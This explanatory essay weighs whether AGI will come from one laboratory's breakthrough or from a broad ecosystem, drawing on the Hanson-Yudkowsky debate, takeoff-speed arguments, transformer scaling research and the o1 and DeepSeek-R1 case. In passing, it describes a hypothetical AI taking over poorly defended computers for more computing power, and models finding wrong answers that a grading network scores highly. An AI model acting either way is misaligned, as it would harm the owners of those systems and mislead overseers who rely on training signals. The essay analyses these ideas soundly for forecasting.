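# Whether AGI will come from one laboratory's breakthrough or from a broad ecosystem

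## The two views and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters disagree about both when it will arrive and where it will come from. Some hold the breakthrough view, that one research advance at one or a few leading laboratories will achieve most of the remaining progress. Others hold the ecosystem view, that AGI, or at least most of its benefit, will build up from many advances spread across many developers and users, so whoever shares and applies AI most widely will gain most. A government that holds the breakthrough view will back the leading laboratory and guard its secrets, while one that holds the ecosystem view will worry more about whether its hospitals and factories use the AI tools already available.

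Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice affects the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI loosely as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires somebody to deploy the machines, so part of that 69-year gap is a guess about adoption. The wording of a question can also move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The dates are old by now, but the gap shows that AI researchers expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do people's work and the full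 automation of that work.

A frontier laboratory is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability; the Western ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or partners. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. A developer follows an ecosystem strategy when it releases models openly or cheaply and tries to get many others to adopt, adapt and improve them. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. People usually quote the lag in months, but the capability gap that a month represents depends on how fast developers are progressing.

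### Three questions people run together

Arguments about the AI race often confuse three questions: whether one advance would be enough to produce AGI, whether the laboratory that made the advance could keep it to itself, and whether being first matters more than using AI widely. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a decisive advance by a single project, but Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that American nuclear dominance lasted just four years. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, thinks many American leaders assume a model of "breakaway" dominance, in which the first country to master AI gets far ahead of the rest. He argues that this requires a defensible breakthrough, and he doubts there is one, partly because Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by months.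 That pattern is decent evidence that a lead is hard to keep at the present pace of progress, but it doesn't rule out a much larger idea that no one has found yet.

Whether being first matters more than wide use depends a lot on what the technology is for. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. On that trend, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Today's AI abilities would become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers, even if the most advanced models stopped improving. A hospital that waited a few years for a cheap version would lose little besides time. But Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial uses such as cyber-defence, where the side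 with the weaker model may lose outright and be unable to make up the loss by buying a better one later. The case for being first is therefore stronger in such contests than in ordinary production, and military examples alone don't establish it for the whole economy.

"Beating" the frontier laboratories is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean reaching AGI before they do, matching them soon afterwards, or gaining more from the technology than they and their home countries do. A developer that always releases its models six months after the leader will not reach AGI first, but it may match the leader soon enough for most purposes, and its country may gain more if its models are used in more factories. Conversely, a laboratory could reach AGI first and see competitors and customers take most of the value. An ecosystem strategy aims most directly at gaining more from the technology. Developers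 who adopt it while behind could reach AGI first only if the missing ideas arose outside the leading laboratories or took a large community to work out.

### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, first set out the argument in full in late 2008, in a long debate by blog post. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with some later material. Today's language models did not exist at the time, which makes the debate more useful in some respects, because both men had to explain the basis for their expectations.

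Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered the nearest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools, and he led a team to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the right idea years before almost anyone else and tighter loops of self-improvement than most technologies allow. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even time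 travel to see modern software would have rescued Engelbart, because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop never closed, because better tools helped Engelbart's team but didn't change the human brains doing the work. He thought this was true of nearly all scientific progress so far. But if an AI writes a better algorithm than the one it uses to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new algorithm and start the next round of research as a better researcher. Yudkowsky expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, to produce at some point a "fast, local" increase in capability, which he nicknamed FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant within one system, which could then quickly deliver technology that would take humans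 decades.

In the post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky used a simple mathematical argument to explain why takeoff should be abrupt. Let $y$ be capability and $t$ time. If an outside force of constant strength improves the AI, then $y = mt$, a straight line, like the growth of a bond whose interest is never reinvested. If capability drives its own improvement, then $dy/dt = my$, and the solution is the exponential $y = e^{mt}$. In a real AI, a whole chain of such relations feeds back on itself. Yudkowsky concluded that the process should either peter out or explode, and that returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way to produce a gentle takeoff, which he called a "keyhole."

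A commenter on the post pointed out that the equation does not support his conclusion. The constant $m$ can take any value, and no particular value separates slow growth from fast. At 0.03 a year capability doubles about every 23 years, and at 250 a year it doubles about once a day. A sharp divide requires something like $dy/dt = my^p$, where growth is slower than exponential if $p$ is below 1 and reaches infinity in finite time if $p$ is above 1. (Yudkowsky said he was not claiming a literal infinity.) Genewein and colleagues call this last kind of growth hyperbolic, and observe that frictions in finite systems typically slow it long before the singular point, which bends the curve into an S.

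Another commenter asked Yudkowsky how he could rule out a takeoff of six months or more when he had said that no calculation could predict a takeoff's path. Yudkowsky compared his claim to estimating how small a target is, which is easier than predicting where an asteroid will go. He argued that timescales that suit humans are a small part of all possible timescales, so an AI takeoff will probably not happen on one of them. This is a reasonable prior but weak evidence about a process that starts inside human institutions, with human researchers setting the pace and human factories making the chips. Measurements of how much each gain in AI speeds up the next would be much stronger evidence, but Genewein and colleagues describe the automation of AI research as having only just begun.

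Besides recursion, Yudkowsky thought a single insight could open up a wide range of problems at once, as calculus did in physics. He took the step from chimpanzee to human as weak evidence that general intelligence might have a threshold where the last few changes make a machine far more powerful. He also described an "overhang", a stock of resources that a system can suddenly start to use. In his example, an AI would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers, or rents a bigger cloud, and gets ten thousand times the computing power. Even if that only made it improve ten times faster, fifty years would become five. There seems to be less of an overhang now than in 2008, because developers already spend enormous sums on computing and leave less of it unused, but the possibility of a missing insight is harder to dismiss.

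Hanson thought it was a mistake to expect such an insight about minds. In a 2010 post, he cited an estimate that the land in and around New York City, without its buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and argued that its value comes mainly from how the city is organised. Nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, use it to design a super-city and take over the world with the profits. Cities work because people got many interdependent details right, and he thought minds also depend on getting many such details right.

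The evidence on AI since then partly supports his view. The computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. According to Genewein and colleagues, these gains come largely from many small, accumulated changes, and less from breakthroughs like the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). But this trend measures how much computing power developers need to reach a level somebody has already reached, so it would barely reflect an idea that made a new ability possible.

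### Why an advance might stay put

Even very fast progress would stay in one place only if something kept it there. Yudkowsky knew this and said that Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". Yudkowsky argued that progress would stay local because it would be hard to share. The AI programs of 2008 had nothing in common internally. One could buy a database of chess games, but nobody sold "cognitive content", the learned knowledge inside a program, in a form that a differently built program could use. It was easier for each program to learn everything afresh. The same barrier would apply to improvements in the code, so an AI that found a way to improve itself could use it at once but would struggle to sell it to an AI built another way. Improvements, and the further gains built on them, would therefore stay where they arose.

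Yudkowsky added an exception for systems with the same architecture and allowed that things might change drastically, which they have. An open-weight model is very nearly the product he looked for and could not find, because it contains learned content that a stranger can download, run and train further for another purpose. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, transfers some ability even when the owner of the stronger model keeps its weights private. If a takeoff stays local today, it will mostly be because a company chose to keep its weights, methods and computing power to itself. That barrier is weaker than the one Yudkowsky described, since staff change jobs, spies steal and customers see the outputs, but companies can deliberately strengthen it.

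On another point, later developments support Yudkowsky. As he understood it, though he warned that he might be wrong, Hanson's most likely future had a large population of specialised AIs, each with good common sense in its own field and none more competent overall than a person. The AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky objected that human-like performance in a field such as biology research draws on a whole mind, and that a mind able to do that job could learn others. He compared expecting the skill alone to expecting an economy that could make toasters but no other appliance. Today's leading models write code, translate and answer biology questions with the same set of weights. General ability is therefore not dispersed among specialised AIs as that scenario required, and a laboratory with the best general model can lead in many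 fields at once.

Yudkowsky also listed the paths he thought possible, which makes his forecasts easier to check than most. One was a mind that performs many tasks well, cannot really redesign itself, and rises smoothly to average human level because its researchers push it there. He thought this less likely and said it would count against his view to some degree. Language models have so far developed much like this. His analysis ruled out researchers pushing such a mind smoothly past the level of a very smart human without it ever gaining insight into its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion, and that part of the disagreement is still open.

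Early in the debate, Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the leading competitor in any race gets ahead of the others. The leader gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpy design") and when past wins help it win again. Rivals stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they need inputs from one another. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions mainly because information leaked much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list after Hanson reworded a sentence, and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output turns back into an input. They broadly accepted the same causes but disagreed about how strong each would be, above all how uneven progress would be and how fast ideas would leak. People can measure both, at least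 roughly, in past cases.

### How large a lead has to be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder chooses to do so. To judge whether one project would gain this advantage alone, he compared how long the transition to superintelligence takes with how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes a week and the next project is six months behind, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If it takes ten years, a six-month lead may matter little. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the transition is and on whether the leader can keep its lead throughout.

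Eric Drexler, an engineer who had earlier written about nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI's growth in capability need not happen inside any single system. He described AI developing as a range of services that each do a bounded task, including some of the steps in developing further AI. Research can then speed up through many tools and firms, without one agent that rewrites itself. This answers Yudkowsky's point about recursion fairly well, since the services together help produce better AI. It gives much less reason to expect many owners, because a single company could run all the services in its own data centres and sell none of the ones that matter for research. Drexler's account supports the ecosystem view only if developers sell or share the important services, or if others can soon build them too.

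Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead disputed the idea of a sudden jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would already transform the world and give its users nearly as much economic growth and military power as AGI would. He called this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

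*Foom and Doom 1*, a more recent defence of the breakthrough view, concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. The exceptions it gives are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few people were looking hard for most of these, whereas many people with a great deal of money are now looking for better AI. That favours Christiano's view that a slightly worse version usually comes first, though it would favour it less if nearly all of those people were searching around the same kind of model.

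Christiano's argument also establishes only that progress will be smooth over time, which leaves room for large gaps between developers. The Astral Codex Ten account presents British economic output as a smooth exponential curve in which the Industrial Revolution hardly shows, yet Britain was far ahead of most of the world for much of that period. Smooth progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. That averages a little over two percentage points a month, so a developer six months behind the leader would have AI that could do about 13 percentage points less of the economy's work, even without a sudden jump in progress.

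Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could plausibly have conquered them. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between four months and three years. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length. The lead might also last, because a company can hoard ideas for a few years more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

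He later found a mistake in the last step and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year. The same 300 ideas now give the leader a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

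Whether the leader can find the other 2,700 depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leading project instead discovers only 10 per cent of its ideas itself and takes the other 90 from public work, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong.

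Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying, which run at the speed of human institutions, may not keep up when research accelerates. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than it was in past accelerations. Another commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo allowed that it might, and that his model was rough. In that toy model, the leader's stock of private ideas keeps growing even as its lead in months collapses, so the shrinking lag is less reassuring if weapons or cyber-attacks depend on having ideas the other side lacks.

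Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones, and that he had in mind a company capturing a government through lobbying and other influence, without a war. The remaining dispute is partly about politics, so measuring model capability won't fully settle it. The exchange does suggest trying to find the share of a leader's progress that comes from work nobody else can see or soon reproduce. Both of the figures discussed for this share are guesses, but Kokotajlo's arithmetic favours the ecosystem view at a tenth, and he thinks it stops doing so somewhere around a third.

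### Four readings of a case

Past advances cannot show what the last step to AGI will be like, but they show how uneven progress has been and how fast it has spread. The same four readings apply to research papers, models and national programmes, from the transformer of 2017 to the open-weight models of 2026.

- How large was the advance? The comparison is with what the existing trend would have delivered anyway, in new abilities or in computing power saved. Large jumps count for Yudkowsky and long runs of small gains for Hanson.
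- How long did it stay with its originator? The clock runs from the originator's first success to the first comparable result elsewhere. When a laboratory publishes its method at once, a short interval shows what the laboratory chose to give away, and much less about what it could have kept.
- What did copying or adopting it require? Sometimes a published paper is enough, or a file to download. Sometimes a rival needs thousands of scarce chips, or a factory has to reorganise its work before the technology pays.
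- Who gained? The originator may earn the revenue while rivals save years of research and users get most of the benefit. This is the hardest of the four to measure, since a user who gets a good model for nothing leaves little trace in anyone's accounts.

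## The transformer and scaling laws, the largest advances so far

The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, is the best candidate for a decisive advance in recent AI. How far it supports the breakthrough view depends on how much of the progress around it came from this one design.

Older evidence suggests that algorithmic progress comes mostly in small steps. In a 2013 study described in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace tracked several fields over decades, including chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had usually contributed between half as much as better hardware and just as much, and that the gains tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. Genewein and colleagues likewise credited most of the efficiency gains in AI to many small changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach,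 Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for language models. They attribute most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer and, far behind it, a correction in how developers chose the size of their models.

### From recurrent networks to attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Before 2017, developers mostly used recurrent networks, usually a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and, after each one, updates a fixed-size list of numbers, which is all it keeps of the text so far. Over the hundreds of updates in a long passage, it loses much of the detail from the start. It also can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once sits largely idle.

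The transformer replaces this chain with a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and a close match gives a high score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

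Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In the sentence "The kettle that I bought in Leeds last spring has stopped working", "has" can draw directly on "kettle". An LSTM would have to carry information about "kettle" through the seven words in between.

In its general form, attention lets every token draw on every other. A model that writes text restricts each token to the ones before it, because it has to predict the later ones. During training the whole passage is available, so the network can process all its positions at once as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very well. However, the number of token pairs to compare grows with the square of the passage's length.

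Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014, before Google's researchers used it in the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, showed that a network could drop the recurrent part and perform better. The transformer was therefore partly a recombination of public work, which fits Hanson's picture of ideas accumulating across a community. But a single paper still changed which design the whole field used.

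### How large to make a model

Transformers made it practical to spend far more on a single training run. Developers then had to decide whether to spend it on a larger network or on more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an answer that favoured larger networks. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from DeepMind, found that this advice was wrong and that most large models had seen far too little text for their size. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

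$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, while the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. Gundlach and colleagues give fitted values of $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With exponents this small, returns diminish quickly, and doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by only about 21 per cent.

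Researchers measure "compute", the arithmetic used in training, in single operations. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $C = 6ND$ operations, about two per parameter per token to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting $D = 20N$ gives $C = 120N^2$, so $N = \sqrt{C/120}$. With $C = 10^{24}$ operations, $N$ is about 91 billion parameters and $D$ about 1.8 trillion tokens. The formula then predicts a loss of $1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92$.

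Under the 2020 advice, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, the same budget would train a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters on only 140 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.03. The difference in loss is small, but by their formulas a developer using the 2022 recipe could reach 2.03 with about one-eighteenth of the compute. The two recipes nearly agree at the much lower budgets that OpenAI had tested, so the mistake wasted a lot of compute only once developers scaled up.

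The figure of 20 is approximate. Minimising the formula directly with the constants above gives a best model for $10^{24}$ operations with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, though its predicted loss is almost the same, at 1.91. *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

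DeepMind tested its recipe on a model called Chinchilla, which was trained with the same compute as its earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and four times as much training data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. DeepMind's correction produced a better model that needed much less compute to run, without any new kind of network.

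### How much came from two changes

Researchers measure an improvement in algorithms by the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2024, Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the total factor for language models between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the individual changes that account for this total.

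Gundlach and colleagues began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older versions, one at a time. Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function (the simple function each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and newer schedules for the size of each training step saved less than 5 per cent. The largest gains were about twofold. The combined gain was also smaller than the separate results suggested. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.43, but reversing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved. Even including the move from LSTMs to transformers,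 the total gain at this scale was only a factor of 6.28.

They found the missing gains when they varied the scale. They trained a series of transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, along with LSTMs of roughly similar size, and plotted loss against compute, $C$. After they subtracted the unavoidable part of the loss, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$. The slopes differ, so no single number describes the transformer's advantage. An LSTM needed about six times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

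Setting the two fitted curves equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's budget and the exponent is $1 - 0.067/0.093$. Each tenfold increase in that budget therefore nearly doubles the advantage. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same slope as a modern one, so later refinements hardly changed how the design scales.

In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2023 levels of compute and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the 2022 recipe for 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else they counted. Because these factors multiply, they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer makes up 72 per cent of the gain and the two changes together make up 88 per cent. The recipe's factor is much smaller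 than the eighteenfold saving above because their 2023 figure follows the trend among notable models, many of them far smaller than a $10^{24}$ run. The first version of the paper had about twice the total gain, 6,930-fold, but attributed a similar share, 89 per cent, to changes whose benefit depends on scale.

The total is a very rough estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post, objects that the experiments stop at about $10^{18}$ operations, and below $10^{17}$ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further. In Gundlach and colleagues' own checks, changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter either way moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two large changes still account for most of it. Their LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since the field has spent years learning how to train large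 transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Counting operations, on the other hand, understates the transformer's advantage because it ignores the time that parallel training saves, which was one of the main reasons to switch. The evidence that the transformer was by far the largest single change in network design seems fairly strong, but the factor of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

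### Why a smooth curve can hide uneven causes

Epoch AI's measurements of the field as a whole look much steadier. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, chosen so that the difference between them predicts the score. They related capability to compute with the equation $c = k \ln F + b$, where $c$ is the capability number, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the training recipe.

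To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models in the same generation share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year. The result is very sensitive to $k$, and across the three generations the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

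This method keeps $k$ fixed, so it assumes that a better recipe shifts the line of capability against compute without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they lacked the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer did change the slope. If they are right, yearly gains could stay steady without a steady supply of new ideas.

If nobody had found another improvement after 2017 and developers had only raised their training compute by 4.2 times a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have increased every year. Anyone comparing new models with LSTMs would have recorded smooth algorithmic progress from a single invention. Gundlach and colleagues made a similar comparison for a series of modern transformers and found that efficiency grew by about 63 per cent a year measured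 against LSTMs, but didn't grow at all against ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) recalculates the first version's total gain of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025 with compute held at $10^{18}$ operations. The gain falls to 155, most of it still from the transformer.

Progress may also have been less steady than a single yearly rate suggests. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one change of pace, they found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, some months before reasoning models arrived. Their method often detects changes that didn't happen, so this is only weak evidence that progress sped up.

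Anson Ho, who gives only his own views in the Epoch AI newsletter post, thinks scale-dependent ideas are only part of the explanation, because capability has recently improved without much growth in training compute. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to 50-fold. At the tenfold rate, it would have fallen by a factor of a million in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the two networks look too similar for better algorithms to explain that gain. Ho suggests most of it came from better training data.

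*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, tested this on small models. The experimenters took one publicly known model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on their work, similarly credits the learning algorithm with the transformer "plus another maybe 10×" since 2018.

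The years since 2019 therefore look more like the slow accumulation that Hanson described, with many groups collecting and filtering text a little better each time. However, this evidence comes from small models, and careful filtering may help large ones much less. The model changes also stopped very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit the experiment could not measure. Progress through data does not necessarily favour an open ecosystem either. The transformer paper and the text in this experiment were public, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Ho's newsletter post, and they can keep what they buy to themselves.

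### What the case gives each side

In 2017 the transformer looked like a smaller advance than it does now. Google's best transformer beat earlier English-to-German translation systems by about two points on a 100-point scale. Forethought reports an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues that an LSTM would already have needed about 91 times as much compute to match a transformer of that time. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, the rate behind the figures from Genewein and colleagues, the transformer provided about four years of progress at once. The estimate is higher if the transformer's own contribution is removed from the trend. The same design later worked for computer code, images and protein structures. This is close to the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, one that allows progress on many problems at once, although it arrived without any self-improving AI.

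The lead in time was short. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. Meta's LLaMA followed the Chinchilla recipe in February 2023, eleven months after DeepMind's paper, and Meta reported that its largest version was competitive with Chinchilla. Google and DeepMind had published both methods promptly, so these intervals are weak evidence of how long a secret would have lasted. Forethought offers an argument that it would not have lasted very long. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, then at today's scale even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, and somebody would notice. That seems right over a decade or so but is much less certain over two or three years, and by Kokotajlo's reckoning a lead of that length could decide a fast race.

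The transformer was easy to copy, because the 2017 paper described the design in full and Google trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Copying Chinchilla meant changing two numbers and finding more text. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's benefit grows with scale, from about a factor of six in a tiny experiment to several hundred at the frontier. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with an extreme model, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough compute to exploit them. A laboratory that publishes such an idea gives it to everyone, but most of the benefit goes to the few who can afford very large training runs. This is one reason limits on Chinese access to chips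 could matter even when Chinese researchers can read every paper.

Google gained a good deal from the transformer. It has used transformers in its search engine since 2019 and remains one of the frontier laboratories. But OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, the first language model with a mass market, and Nvidia sold the chips that most laboratories needed to train such models. Users gained too, including the many developers who now build on open-weight transformers without paying Google anything. Supporters of the breakthrough view could hardly ask for a larger or more concentrated advance than the transformer, yet Google ended up sharing the frontier with several rivals. Those rivals were mostly companies with enough money to train at a similar scale, so the case is better evidence for a small group of leaders than for a broad ecosystem.

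## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an advance matched in four months

OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, so o1 is a better test than the transformer or Chinchilla of how long a laboratory can keep a valuable method to itself. OpenAI released a first version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored close to the full o1, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

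### What OpenAI revealed

Both o1 and R1 are reasoning models. Unlike ordinary language models, they write out their working before they answer, often in thousands of tokens, and may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and had known since 2022 that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. OpenAI went further and trained o1 to reason well through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

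OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a large gain on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, scored 9 per cent, o1-preview scored 45 per cent, and the full o1, which was still unreleased, scored 74 per cent. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only to 13 per cent.

OpenAI withheld the details of o1's training. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But rivals could still learn a good deal from the announcement, which named reinforcement learning as the method, included several examples of o1-preview's reasoning, and charted accuracy rising smoothly with the compute used for training and for thinking. In an October talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three OpenAI researchers described how the training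 had taught o1 to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with a strong base model, V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens to predict text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests. From this base DeepSeek first made R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples from people.

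*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each training step used 32 questions in maths, coding, science or logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differed. A program then marked them, comparing maths answers with the known solution and running computer code against a set of tests. For maths, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The model could also receive a further reward for putting its working and its answer in the right places, but nobody graded the working itself.

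Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that this kind of training suits maths and code because their answers can be verified. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, since a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. It also avoided using a second neural network to grade answers to the reasoning questions, because in long training runs models tend to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly.

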